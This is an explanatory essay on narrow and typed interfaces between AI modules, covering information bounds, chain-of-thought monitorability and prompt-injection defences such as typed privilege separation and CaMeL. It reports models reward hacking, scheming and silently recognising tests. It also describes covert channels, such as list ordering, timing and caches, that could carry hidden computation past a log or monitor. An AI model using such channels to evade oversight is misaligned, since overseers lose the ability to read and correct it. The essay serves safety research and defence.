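# Narrow and typed interfaces between the modules of an AI system: what they limit and what they cost

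## What modules and interfaces are, and why some people want the interfaces narrow

An AI system can be a single network that turns camera images into motor commands, or it can consist of several parts that pass messages. A module is a part with its own inputs and outputs, and usually its own learned settings. An interface is the declared channel through which one module sends messages to another. A common division has three modules. Perception turns raw sensor readings into a description of what is there. A world model represents the state of the environment and predicts how it will change. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* compares it to a snow globe that the system carries inside itself and uses to try out decisions before acting on them. A planner chooses actions, often by consulting the world model.

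### A warehouse robot

A robot that fetches boxes in a warehouse might have a camera module, a planner and a world model. For each image, the camera module sends the planner a list of up to ten objects. Each entry has three fields, which are a class from a fixed set of 16 (box, pallet, person, forklift and so on), a cell on a 256-by-256 grid laid over the floor, and one of four confidence levels. The planner gets nothing else from the camera. Before the robot moves, the planner sends the list and a candidate route to the world model, which predicts where the forklift will be in three seconds and whether the route crosses its path. If it does, the planner tries another route.

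A technician can read the list. When the robot drives into a pallet, the log shows whether the camera module left the pallet out or the planner received it and drove on regardless. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026), a design proposal for perception systems made of specialist modules, counts this among the main advantages of splitting a system up: engineers can inspect and debug each module's output on its own. The same proposal holds that a failure in one module does not destabilise the whole, which seems too hopeful for the warehouse, where the planner has no way of recovering a pallet missing from the list. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that when engineers train each module for a different objective, the interfaces between them are often what breaks in physical use. (It advocates a rival design that runs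 on one principle throughout, so it has a stake in the matter.)

The robot system in *D-World* (2026) is a real counterpart to the warehouse example. Its perception module, SENSE, and its planning module, PLAN, exchange only explicit representations: a simulated twin of the scene with ranges of uncertainty, revisions to the twin, expectations, measured evidence, and notes and questions in ordinary language. This interface is much looser than the warehouse list, because a note in English can carry almost anything. The two modules also share observations and history, so information can reach PLAN without passing through the twin, whereas the warehouse planner receives only the list.

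### The list and the latent vector

The camera module could instead send the planner a latent vector, which is a row of numbers taken from inside a neural network, the kind of program that most current AI systems use. A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes in a row of numbers, multiplies and adds them using stored numbers called weights, and passes a new row to the next layer. The weights are set by training, not by hand. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights, measures the error in the output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes the changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, likes to quote his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are grown more than they are built.

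A latent vector is a row of numbers partway through a network. The later layers use these numbers, but no person has fixed what any of them means. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, take in and produce text but use latent vectors internally. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes how the model cuts text into chunks called tokens, converts them to numbers and passes these through the layers, the last of which produces a token. People can read the tokens, but a latent vector may be thousands of numbers long, and *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that a plan to hack some websites would look just like any other string of decimals.

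Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers replace the list with a vector of a thousand numbers. The robot may well get better at its job, because the vector can convey things the list has no field for, such as a crushed corner on a box or a wet floor. A full list needs about 220 bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, while the vector can hold many thousands. But the technician loses the log. Some researchers expect the field to accept that tradeoff and go further. *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026) reports that Vincent Sitzmann of MIT expects integrated models to skip the conventional intermediate representations of computer vision altogether. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) says it is still useful to define a planner as a system that takes in observations and puts out actions, but notes that the most interesting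 research increasingly blurs such boundaries on purpose.

How the engineers train the modules matters as much as what they connect them with. If they train them separately, the camera module learns from labelled photographs and the planner learns from correct lists. In joint training, the robot's final error, such as a collision, passes back through the planner, across the interface and into the camera module, whose weights then change in whatever way makes its messages more useful to the planner. Nothing in this process keeps the word "forklift" tied to its meaning. If reporting a forklift where there is only a wet patch makes the planner slow down at the right moment, training will favour the false report. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not count a channel as readable if training has passed its error signal back through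 it, because the resulting changes need not correspond to any meaning a person could understand.

### The claim, and three reasons to care about it

The argument for narrow interfaces is that if modules can exchange only a few messages, or only messages of strictly fixed types, then little hidden computation can run across them. Hidden computation here means computation that affects what the system does but leaves no readable trace at any interface. Eric Drexler has made an argument of this kind about the boundaries between components. Limiting the number of messages and fixing their types are separate conditions. The warehouse list is narrow because it is limited to ten entries, and typed because each class must be one of 16 named things. Neither condition limits how much a module computes between messages, so a very large planner could still do a lot of computation on a very short list.

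People have come to want such interfaces for three different reasons, and the literatures hardly overlap.

One reason to want narrow interfaces is oversight. Most current language models do a limited number of computation steps for each token, so on a hard problem they write intermediate results as text, called the chain of thought, which they read back as input. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes the argument that sufficiently long chains of reasoning have to pass through this text. The chain of thought is in effect an interface between the model and itself, and people can read it. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that reading it has already exposed intentional hallucinations, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success)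 and scheming. The Forum also advises developers, all else equal, to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial work, at least until researchers can get similar insight from a model's internals.

This became a public dispute in September 2026. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a press report that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a technique that loops computation inside the network, so the model has less need to write anything down. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and did not deny the recurrence. A week later, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture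 on monitorability* (2026) extended the concern from one model's reasoning to messages between models. It asks companies to disclose whether their AI agents communicate in latent vectors or keep shared memories in them.

A module's internal workings can stay hidden even when the text it passes through its interface is readable. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that translates latent vectors into English. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations suggested that the model recognised a test more than five percent of the time, but in most of those its written reasoning almost never mentioned this. The rates are somewhat uncertain because the translator is itself a trained network, but the gap between the translations and the written reasoning is hard to dismiss.

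The second reason is security. A language model that reads web pages or emails can mistake text in them for instructions, and attackers exploit this by planting commands, a technique known as prompt injection. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) applies an old rule of computer security, that each component should have only the privileges it needs, so that untrusted data has little influence on powerful tools. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule through a typed interface. A quarantined model, which cannot act, reads the untrusted text and passes values to a privileged model, which acts but never sees the text. These values can only be whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, or choices from a list that the designer has vetted. In the paper's shopping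 agent, the quarantined model reads each customer review and returns two integers, one of them a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly the review supports the product. A review that ends with an instruction to buy something else can change the integers but cannot pass the instruction to the privileged model. The success rate of attacks fell to zero across shopping, calendar and bug-fixing agents.

The guarantee covers commands but not misleading content, which Jacob and colleagues put outside their threat model. A dishonest rave review will still come through as a 9. The same limit applies to the warehouse robot. Taping a sheet that reads "take this to the loading dock" to a box has no effect, because the list has no field for words, but disguising a box as a pallet may have a large effect.

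The third reason has nothing to do with safety. Some machine-learning researchers think that narrow channels between modules help a system generalise, that is, cope with combinations of familiar things that it did not meet in training. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, start from human language: two people may have quite different experience of cats, yet the shared word lets them communicate. In their method one part of a network may not send an arbitrary vector to another. The method cuts the vector into $G$ segments and replaces each segment with the nearest of $L$ vectors in a shared codebook, so that only $L^G$ different messages are possible. They report substantially better generalisation in three types of network, and they prove a bound that suggests why. Take any score computed from the message, with a fixed maximum size. With probability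 at least $1-\delta$, its average over $n$ training examples differs from its true average, for each possible message, by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{G\ln L+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For an unrestricted vector of $m$ numbers, the bound replaces $G\ln L$ with $m\ln(4\sqrt{nm})$ and adds a term for noise. With Liu and colleagues' illustrative sizes ($G=15$, $L=30$, $m$ around 100,000), $G\ln L$ is about 51 and $m\ln(4\sqrt{nm})$ is over 700,000. These are upper limits on the error, not measurements of it, so their ratio overstates the difference to expect in practice.

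*Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (2022) collects the hypotheses behind this line of work. Real data may come from sparse interactions among a few variables, which a narrow channel would match. Specialised modules may also keep working when recombined in new ways, and each may need fewer examples to learn its job. According to the paper's theorem, a tighter channel improves generalisation if the training error stays equal, but this condition is demanding because a tighter channel often makes the training task harder. Experiments on modularity are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of narrowness. Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, separated perception from navigation in a network that follows instructions in a simulated world, and reported gains of 70% and 40% in exact matches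 on two tests that earlier methods had handled poorly. They also added extra training data, and credit the modular network with being able to use it. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, found on three sets of questions about images that the degree of modularity mattered a great deal, especially at the stage that first encodes the image, and that it needed tuning.

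These three purposes can conflict. The codebook of Liu and colleagues comes out of training, so a technician who finds symbol 7 in the log learns little from it. An interface that carries a single true-or-false value leaves almost nothing for an attacker to use or for an overseer to read. Free English text suits the overseer well, but Jacob and colleagues forbid it.

### Interfaces that nobody designed

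Engineers built the interfaces described so far. In *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, a post online by the beginning of January 2023, the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that trained networks also develop their own interfaces, and that these are the best places to look inside a network.

Ruthenis's argument begins with a customer who can supply resources and an artist who can make sculptures. To order a sculpture, the customer needs a message that picks it out from all the possible ones, and the artist must interpret that message the same way every time. If there are only a few possible sculptures, the customer can order by number. If there are a great many, it is easier to describe the parts (how many figures, what expression on each face), and the messages acquire a regular structure, a data format. Ruthenis then supposes that a network contains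 specialised modules that have to cooperate. They face the same problem, and training should push them towards the same solution. This would help anyone studying the network in two ways. Decoding one format would make every message in it readable, which is far less work than working out features one at a time. And because an interface exists to carry messages between two components, changing a message should have predictable effects and few side effects, whereas changes to a network's weights are known for breaking other things.

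As likely modules Ruthenis names a world model, a planner, and a crowd of learned rules of thumb that particular situations trigger. He expects each rule of thumb to draw on the world model in its own way, with no common format. The channels around the world model and the planner look more promising to him:

- from the world model to the planner, which exists mainly to draw on what the world model contains;
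- from the planner to the world model, since a capable planner would discover new concepts and need to write them in;
- from the planner to itself, so that it can take up its own earlier reasoning in a long plan, though much of this might simply sit in the world model;
- from the outside world to everything else, with the world model itself as the interface.

He is most excited by the last of these and by the planner's write access. If the world model is an interface, all of it should follow a consistent format, and he suggests that being able to navigate and edit it freely might solve the whole problem of making an AI's aims match people's. He bases this suggestion on an analogy with a sculptor, which is weak support for such a large claim.

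Readers of the post raised two good objections. One reader, who had spent five years reading the source code of a widely used database, pointed to a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and sits in the inner loop of almost every query. After 20 years of optimisation the function works, but in his view it has no clear module boundaries, and he expected training to take the easiest shortcut in the same way. Another reader replied that the function's own comments divide it into five phases and that each condition uses only a few of the variables, so some modularity survives. The second objection seems to me to merit more weight. Researchers tend to look for places where few connections cross, but people understand a description because it uses human concepts. Those places would match human concepts only if something like the natural abstraction hypothesis is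 true, which says that different learners, including people, converge on the same high-level concepts. Otherwise, a channel inside a network could be narrow and consistent but carry concepts that people don't recognise.

Some newer evidence suggests that training can produce a shared internal structure that nobody designed. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) describes Anthropic's July 2026 finding that patterns in a subset of its Claude models' inner computations are analogous to one prominent model of conscious thought, and reports that the analogy led to a new technique for reading the models. This is loosely consistent with Ruthenis's conjecture, but it does not locate a planner, a world model, or a boundary between them.

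His argument therefore remains a conjecture about what training produces when nobody specifies an interface. The warehouse list is different because its designers specified the format beforehand, so nobody has to discover it. We still need to check whether the modules keep to the declared meaning and whether any information bypasses it. Ruthenis himself has since moved towards building a world model. His *Research Agenda* of September 2025 proposes a process that would output a separate one in a symbolic language, with a language such as Python as the starting point, so that understanding it would be more like learning a huge codebase than deciphering a network. He describes one of the three subproblems as basically untouched.

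## How many bits an interface carries

The designers of the warehouse list fixed its format in advance, so we can calculate by hand the most information it could carry. An interface's width is this maximum, measured in bits per message, per second or per task. The calculation uses information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to find out how much telegraph and telephone lines could transmit. In this theory, a yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely.

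### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of a message $M$ measures how uncertain the receiver is about it before it arrives. If message $m$ comes with probability $p(m)$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(M)=-\sum_m p(m)\log_2 p(m).$$

With $N$ possible messages, the entropy is at most $\log_2 N$, and it reaches that limit only if all the messages are equally likely. The class field in the warehouse list has 16 values, so its entropy is at most 4 bits. If nine objects in ten are boxes and the other 15 classes share the remaining tenth equally, the entropy falls to 0.86 bits, because a receiver who always guesses "box" is usually right.

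Mutual information measures how much a message reveals about something else, $X$:

$$I(X;M)=H(M)-H(M\mid X),$$

where $H(M\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the message that remains for someone who already knows $X$. Suppose the camera module chose each object's confidence level by rolling a four-sided die. The field would have 2 bits of entropy and no mutual information with the scene. Now suppose the module copied the level from two bits of its own internal state. The field might still reveal nothing about the scene, but it would reveal 2 bits about the module. A figure for information is therefore incomplete until we know what the information is about, and with hidden computation it will often be about the sender and not the warehouse.

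Capacity is the most mutual information that a channel allows between what the sender puts in, $X$, and what the receiver gets out, $Y$, if the sender uses the channel as well as possible:

$$C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

A channel that delivers one of $N$ messages without error has a capacity of $\log_2 N$ bits. Noise lowers this capacity. Shannon proved that a sender with a good enough code can transmit at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired, and that no code can achieve this at a rate above capacity.

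### What a planner cannot learn from a message

Let $X$ be the scene, $M$ the list, and $A$ anything the planner works out from the list, including its choice of action. If the planner has no other access to the scene, the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(X;A)\le I(X;M)\le H(M)\le \log_2 N.$$

The proof takes one line. There are two ways to split up the information that $M$ and $A$ together hold about the scene:

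$$I(X;M)+I(X;A\mid M)=I(X;A)+I(X;M\mid A).$$

The second term on the left is zero because, once the list is fixed, the planner's work does not depend on anything else in the scene. The second term on the right cannot be negative. So $I(X;A)$ cannot be larger than $I(X;M)$.

The planner can still infer things the list doesn't state. It can work out that two pallets leave no room for a forklift between them, and it may have learned in training that pallets tend to stand near the loading dock. But if two scenes produce the same list, the planner can't tell them apart. If the list omits the crushed corner of a box, a planner ten times the size would be no better at detecting it.

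The proof also applies if $X$ is a plan that the camera module has worked out internally, rather than the scene. Then at most 220 bits of the plan can reach the planner in any one list. The inequality does not limit the computation used to produce a message. The proof also requires that the planner have no other access to $X$, a condition that real systems often break.

### Counting the list

Each object takes 22 bits: 4 for its class (one of 16), 16 for its cell on the floor grid (one of 65,536), and 2 for its confidence level (one of four). A full list of ten objects takes 220 bits, or 2,200 bits per second if the camera module sends ten lists a second. Allowing shorter lists as well adds less than a millionth of a bit per list. Successive lists are similar, since a forklift moves little in a tenth of a second, so the module conveys well below 2,200 bits of information per second.

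Some of those bits don't describe what is on the floor. If the list means only "these objects are here", the order of its entries has no meaning, but the camera module can still vary it. Ten distinct entries have $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders, so the order can carry $\log_2 10!\approx 21.8$ bits, a tenth of the list's width. Training could lead the module to use the order to carry other information, while every entry in the technician's log stayed true. At ten lists a second, the order can carry 218 bits per second, or about 98 kilobytes an hour, enough for a text of some 15,000 words.

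An ordinary program that belongs to neither module can easily fix this by sorting each list into a fixed order before passing it on, which leaves about 198 bits. The planner loses no useful information unless the designers meant the order to convey something, such as nearness to the robot. In that case, the same program can check that the order is correct.

The calculation works for other formats too. The result is the logarithm of the ratio of the number of messages the format allows to the number of situations its designers meant it to distinguish. For the unsorted list, this ratio is $10!$.

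### One token and one vector

A token from a language model's vocabulary of 131,072 is one of $2^{17}$ possibilities, so it carries at most 17 bits. A latent vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, nominally carries 65,536 bits, as much as 3,855 such tokens, or several pages of text. An interface that passes text is therefore narrow only if the text is kept short.

Both figures are upper bounds. Text is predictable, so a token's entropy given the preceding words is usually far below 17 bits. A vector's effective width is smaller than its nominal width for two main reasons.

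One is noise. In the standard textbook case, where the noise is random and bell-shaped and the average power of the signal is $S$ against $P$ for the noise, each number carries at most

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{P}\right)$$

bits. If the typical size of the noise is a third of that of the signal, $S/P$ is 9 and each number carries 1.66 bits. The whole vector then carries about 6,800 bits, roughly a tenth of the nominal figure but still 400 times what a token can hold. Many networks add no noise when they run, but rounding has a similar effect, and so does a receiving module that responds in the same way to slightly different numbers.

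The other cause is training, which pushes a network to put more information in a vector only when that reduces its error. Many of the 4,096 numbers may rise and fall together. If they varied in only 200 independent directions, each with the noise just described, the effective width would be about 330 bits.

An engineer who wants a guarantee can't rely on this second reduction, because further training could start to use the spare capacity. The noise lowers the guaranteed limit only if it comes from a fixed part of the system that training cannot change. Otherwise the safe figure is the nominal 65,536.

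### All paths and all steps

A limit on each message does little to restrict the total if there are many messages. Over an eight-hour shift, the warehouse list can carry about 63 million bits, or 8 megabytes. How much of this can affect a single decision depends on the planner's memory. If the planner starts afresh with every list, each decision draws on only the 220 bits in that list. If it keeps notes, a decision late in the shift can also draw on earlier lists, up to the size of the notes.

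The sum also has to include side paths, meaning routes of influence other than the declared interface. If the planner receives messages $M_1,\dots,M_T$ through the interface and signals $S_1,\dots,S_T$ by some other route, then

$$I(X;M_1,\dots,M_T,S_1,\dots,S_T)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\log_2 N_M+\log_2 N_S\bigr),$$

where $N_M$ and $N_S$ are the numbers of possible messages and signals at each step. A side path can be as small as timing. If the camera module can delay each list by any of 16 amounts that the planner can tell apart, this adds 4 bits per list, or 40 per second. It can also be far wider than the interface. A shared memory into which the camera module writes one 4,096-number vector every second would carry up to 30 times as much as the list, and the log of the lists would look the same as before. In D-World, where the two modules share observations and history, the width of the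 messages therefore says little about how much one module can learn from the other.

### A narrow code beside a wide state

It is easy to count the wrong thing, as the Dreamer agents show. These agents learn a world model and learn to act by practising inside it. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes the second version, DreamerV2, which plays Atari video games. At each step $t$, its world model turns the current image $x_t$ into a code $z_t$ of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The code holds at most $32\times5=160$ bits, whereas the image, at 64 by 64 grey pixels of 8 bits each, holds up to 32,768. By this count, the agent has a narrower interface than the warehouse robot.

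But the actor, the module that chooses the actions $a_t$, also reads a recurrent state $h_t$, a vector of 600 numbers that the world model updates at every step. At 16 bits a number the state nominally holds 9,600 bits, so the code makes up less than 2% of the width that reaches the actor. The parts fit together as follows:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(a_t\mid h_t,z_t).$$

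The image appears only in the middle expression. So anything the recurrent state holds about past images must have come through earlier codes, and each new image can add at most 160 bits. DreamerV2 makes 15 decisions per second of play, so the codes can carry up to 2,400 bits per second, close to the warehouse figure. In four seconds, they could carry as many bits as the recurrent state can nominally hold.

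The code limits how fast information about the game gets in. It doesn't limit the actor to reading 160 bits at any one moment, and it doesn't make the recurrent state, a latent vector, readable. A log of only the codes would contain the raw information behind the actor's decisions but not the world model's processing of it.

A code can also omit information that it has ample room for. DreamerV2 matched or beat the older agents on most games but did badly at Video Pinball. Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel, so omitting it hardly changes the error that the world model is trained to reduce. Specifying the position of one pixel on a 64-by-64 screen takes only 12 bits. If they are right, the problem was the training objective rather than the width of the code, and by the data processing inequality, no improvement to the actor could then have recovered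 the ball's position.

Training also limits how many bits the code carries. The world model predicts each code before it sees the image, and training penalizes the difference between this prediction and the code's distribution after the model sees the image. On average, this difference is an upper limit on how much the code reveals about the image beyond what the recurrent state already held. For the third version, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, waive the penalty while the difference is below 1.44 bits per step, because a model under a constant penalty could make its codes perfectly predictable by putting almost nothing in them. They also mix 1% pure randomness into every variable of the code. In the default model a variable has 64 values, or 6 bits, and the added randomness lowers its capacity by only about 0.14 bits. The penalty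 may well have a much larger effect, but only the added randomness guarantees a reduction.

The default recurrent state has grown to 8,192 numbers, nominally 131,072 bits. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses DreamerV3 as its representative of this kind of world model, with the same division into a recurrent state and a discrete code.

### How a cache defeats a limit per step

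Sheffield and colleagues point out a further weakness of per-step limits. They want to measure how much computation a model can do in sequence between points that people can read. In an appendix, they consider a simple rule that would need hardly any human judgement, which is to count as readable any point where the model outputs only a few bits at a time. But language models use caches, which store intermediate results so that the model need not recompute them for each new token. One pass through the network could work out thousands of bits at once and store them in the cache, and each of the next several thousand passes could fetch its output from there with almost no further computation. Every pass would stay within the limit, but the system might do exactly what it would do without one.

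The warehouse robot could do the same. Its camera module could compose a description of 22,000 bits in one frame and release it over the next hundred. The data processing inequality still holds, since the planner gets no more than 220 bits with each list. But sending few bits at a time doesn't imply that the module does little work between one message and the next, because it can do all the work in one frame and have none to do for 99 of the hundred.

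Sheffield and colleagues suggest tying the number of bits to the amount of computation rather than banning caching, which is an ordinary way of saving effort. One version of the rule caps the total bits passing through the bottlenecks at a fixed fraction of the arithmetic operations the model performs. Another requires that no token take more than a fixed multiple of the average number of operations per token, excluding the initial reading of the prompt. They see problems with both. Too strict a fraction would rule out the smallest of the large models, and real-time control of robots may need a lot of output for little computation, or steps of very uneven length, so it might have to be judged case by case. They also mention, without endorsing it, a theoretical argument that tight limits backfire because a model allowed few tokens has more incentive to pack hidden content into each one.

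A cache can also be a side path, depending on what writes to it, what reads it, and when. In an ordinary language model, anyone could recompute the cache from the weights and the preceding input, so it adds no information beyond that input. But if two modules with different inputs share a cache, or a model stores vectors in one session and reads them in another, the cache can carry extra information, and those bits have to be counted in the total.

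### A guess at a safe width

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has given numbers for how narrow an interface should be when the receiver is a person. *Universality and Security Amplification* considers a scheme in which many copies of a helpful overseer answer a hard question together, each handling a small piece of it by text. Some messages, which Christiano calls attacks, might turn an overseer against the group, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Extra copies don't protect the group, because an argument that corrupts one will corrupt them all. He proposes that the group break complex questions into simpler pieces, so that no copy ever sees a question complex enough to contain an attack.

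To define "complex", he imagines that someone asks him to pick a question at random by any method that isn't actively malicious. If question $Q$ comes up with probability $\mu(Q)$, its complexity is $-\log\mu(Q)$. Half the time he would pick a random question and then one of the $N$ subquestions that arise in answering it. A subquestion $Q'$ therefore has a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\mu(Q_i),$$

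where the $Q_i$ are all the questions that lead to it. If none of these accounts for more than $1/2N$ of their combined probability, $Q'$ is at least as probable as any of them, and so no more complex. With 16 subquestions per question, each has to discard about five bits about the question it came from. "When did this happen?" manages it easily, since it could come up in asking whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Christiano doubts his own definition and says outright that it cannot be the right one.

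The numbers are based on how many questions testers could produce. Someone who invents a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. He suspects that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as they would by picking questions at random, so testing the equivalent of 100 million random questions seems feasible. He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. He feels "pretty safe" with $10^8$ questions and "pretty unsafe" with $10^{30}$, and doesn't know where in between the attacks would begin.

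$10^8$ possibilities are about 27 bits, and $10^{30}$ are about 100. The conversion needs care because Christiano is counting random picks, not message length, and a long everyday question may be more probable than a short string of nonsense. But he also describes the result as an overseer who can respond only to the billion most common questions, and the size of a fixed set like this does give the width, about 30 bits. By these figures, one entry of the warehouse list, at 22 bits, is safe. Two entries fall in the range he is unsure about, and the full list is far beyond it. Six tokens of 17 bits each also exceed the upper figure.

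The lower threshold rests on a testing budget and the upper one on intuition, and both concern people, who can be persuaded. A planner that treats the list as numbers will have different weaknesses, so the thresholds don't transfer to it. The reasoning behind the lower threshold still applies, and more strongly. At a millisecond per trial, a program could try all 4.2 million possible single entries on the planner in 70 minutes, but no computer could try all $2^{220}$ full lists. Exhaustive testing also assumes that the planner has no memory, because a planner with memory would have to be tested on sequences of lists.

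Limiting each message to 27 bits would not keep the group's computation small. Christiano notes that people could write the overseer's answers to all the simple questions into a giant lookup table. If the questions are rich enough, a system could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by consulting the table often enough. The whole system can also be unsafe even if each answer is safe. In his example, a group asks what the user wants, then asks which behaviour would be best according to those values. Both questions are short and look innocent, but together they make the system optimise for its own estimate of someone's values, which is not the cooperative behaviour he wants.

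The main objection to such a narrow overseer, raised by other researchers interested in the approach, is that it could not compete with systems that have no such limit. *Universality and Security Amplification* concedes part of the point, with an example from Wei Dai. A person who has learned French from many sentences can translate a new one, but may be unable to say how, and so cannot divide the job into pieces. If no translator sees the whole sentence, the quality falls. After enough rounds of dividing, the group may know no French at all and be left with advice such as "consult a dictionary". Christiano answers that the group need not hold every skill itself if it can learn to make good use of outside sources, including human experts. This might work for translation, where dictionaries and translators exist, but it seems less likely to work for a skill that nobody has written down. Christiano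 also acknowledges a tradeoff, since consulting outsiders exposes the system to the untrusted messages that the narrow interface was meant to keep out.

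## What a type adds to a limit on bits

The 220 bits of a full warehouse list could instead hold 27 characters of English at 8 bits each, and the command "take this to the dock" needs only 21. A limit on width restricts how many different messages an interface allows, but not which ones, so it cannot distinguish a list of ten pallets from a short command. A type can, because it consists of two rules about the messages. The rule of form specifies what a message must look like. In the warehouse list, each entry must have three fields, and the first must be one of 16 classes. The rule of meaning specifies what the receiver should take the message to mean, which here is that an object of the given class is now in the given cell.

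### Form and meaning

Software can enforce the rule of form completely. The older method is a parser, a program that checks each finished message against the rule and rejects it if it doesn't fit. With language models, engineers can also use constrained decoding, which acts while the model is writing. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token, and the decoding software sets to zero the probability of any token that could not continue a valid message. If the rule allows only "yes" and "no", the model cannot write anything else, whatever it has just read. A forced format may, however, affect how good the model's answers are.

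Neither method ensures that a message is true or keeps its intended meaning. The parser accepts "no obstacle" whether or not the floor is clear. The message may be false because dirt on the lens hid a pallet. Or the camera module may have learned to use it for something else, just as joint training can turn "forklift" into a signal to slow down. The log would then look normal but still mislead the technician.

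Comparing successive messages helps a little. If a forklift can drive at most 5 metres per second, it moves at most half a metre between one list and the next, so a program can reject a list in which the forklift has crossed the hall. But this check misses false messages that are physically plausible. Data from a laser scanner could contradict a false "no obstacle", but someone then has to trust that the scanner's messages mean what they should.

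### From yes or no to free text

Designers can choose how much a type lets through. In the warehouse, the options look roughly like this:

| Type | Example | What it excludes | What a checker can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Route blocked: yes" | Everything but the answer to one question | The message is one of two values |
| One of a fixed list | "Pallet" | Any class the designers did not list | The class is on the list |
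| Bounded number | "3.5 metres to the nearest object" | Words, and values out of range | Range and number of decimals |
| Record | Class, cell and confidence level | Missing or extra fields | Each field, and whether the fields fit together |
| Logical statement | "No forklift enters cells 40 to 60 within three seconds" | Commands, and anything the vocabulary has no symbol for | Grammar, and whether the statement contradicts or follows from others |
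| Program | "For each cell on the route, stop if the world model reports a forklift" | Operations that the language lacks | In a small enough language, which tools the program can call and with what data |
| Free text | "The box by the door looks wet" | Nothing | Length and character set |

For the first four types, designers can count the possible messages. A distance of up to 50 metres, in steps of 0.1 metres, has 501 possible values and needs about 9 bits. The other three types have no limit on width unless someone caps their length.

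A number belongs among the countable types only if it has bounds. The character codes for "take this to the dock", joined together, form a whole number of 51 digits. A type that allows any whole number therefore allows any text, and safety then depends on the receiver not decoding it. Jacob and colleagues argue that integers cannot carry a command because a command requires some free text, but they also cap the length of arrays to prevent decoding attacks, so their types still rely partly on a limit on bits.

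Logical statements let software check the most. It can verify step by step that "the route is clear for two seconds" follows from the list and a rule about how fast forklifts move. It can't verify the list itself, so the conclusion may be wrong if the camera module missed a pallet, even when the proof is valid.

How much software can check about a program depends heavily on the language the program is written in. In a general-purpose language, no checker can decide for every program whether it will stop. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a design for language-model agents, therefore has the planner write its plans in a language with only six kinds of step. A plan can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, have an isolated model extract data from a text, show something to the user, branch, or repeat steps for each item in a collection. It can't do arithmetic or define functions, and each branch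 depends on a single simple test. Before a plan runs, software can then trace which values could reach which tools. It can establish that a bank account number copied from an invoice would reach the payment tool, but not whether the number is the right one.

### Types against planted instructions

Most of the measurements come from language-model agents that read emails, web pages or bug reports. Their designs go back to the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Jacob and colleagues take their division into a privileged and a quarantined model from this pattern. In the strict version, the quarantined model's answers go into variables that the privileged model can pass on by name but never read. For example, the privileged model can send the user's manager a summary of today's emails without reading it, so a command planted in one of the emails cannot change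 the plan.

*CaMeL* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds a complete system on this pattern. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes it, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores whatever the quarantined model extracts. Each stored value has a record of where it came from and who may read it, and a policy uses these records to allow or refuse each tool call. The privileged model never sees the extracted values, so the quarantined model cannot send it a message of any type.

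This is very safe against planted commands, but the agent completes far fewer tasks. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the data. No attack succeeded, compared with 41.5% against an undefended agent, but the share of tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival design and allowed CaMeL only three attempts at a plan instead of ten, but they put the original result at only about 35%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls CaMeL's task performance comparable, which seems too generous given these figures, although another model might do better.

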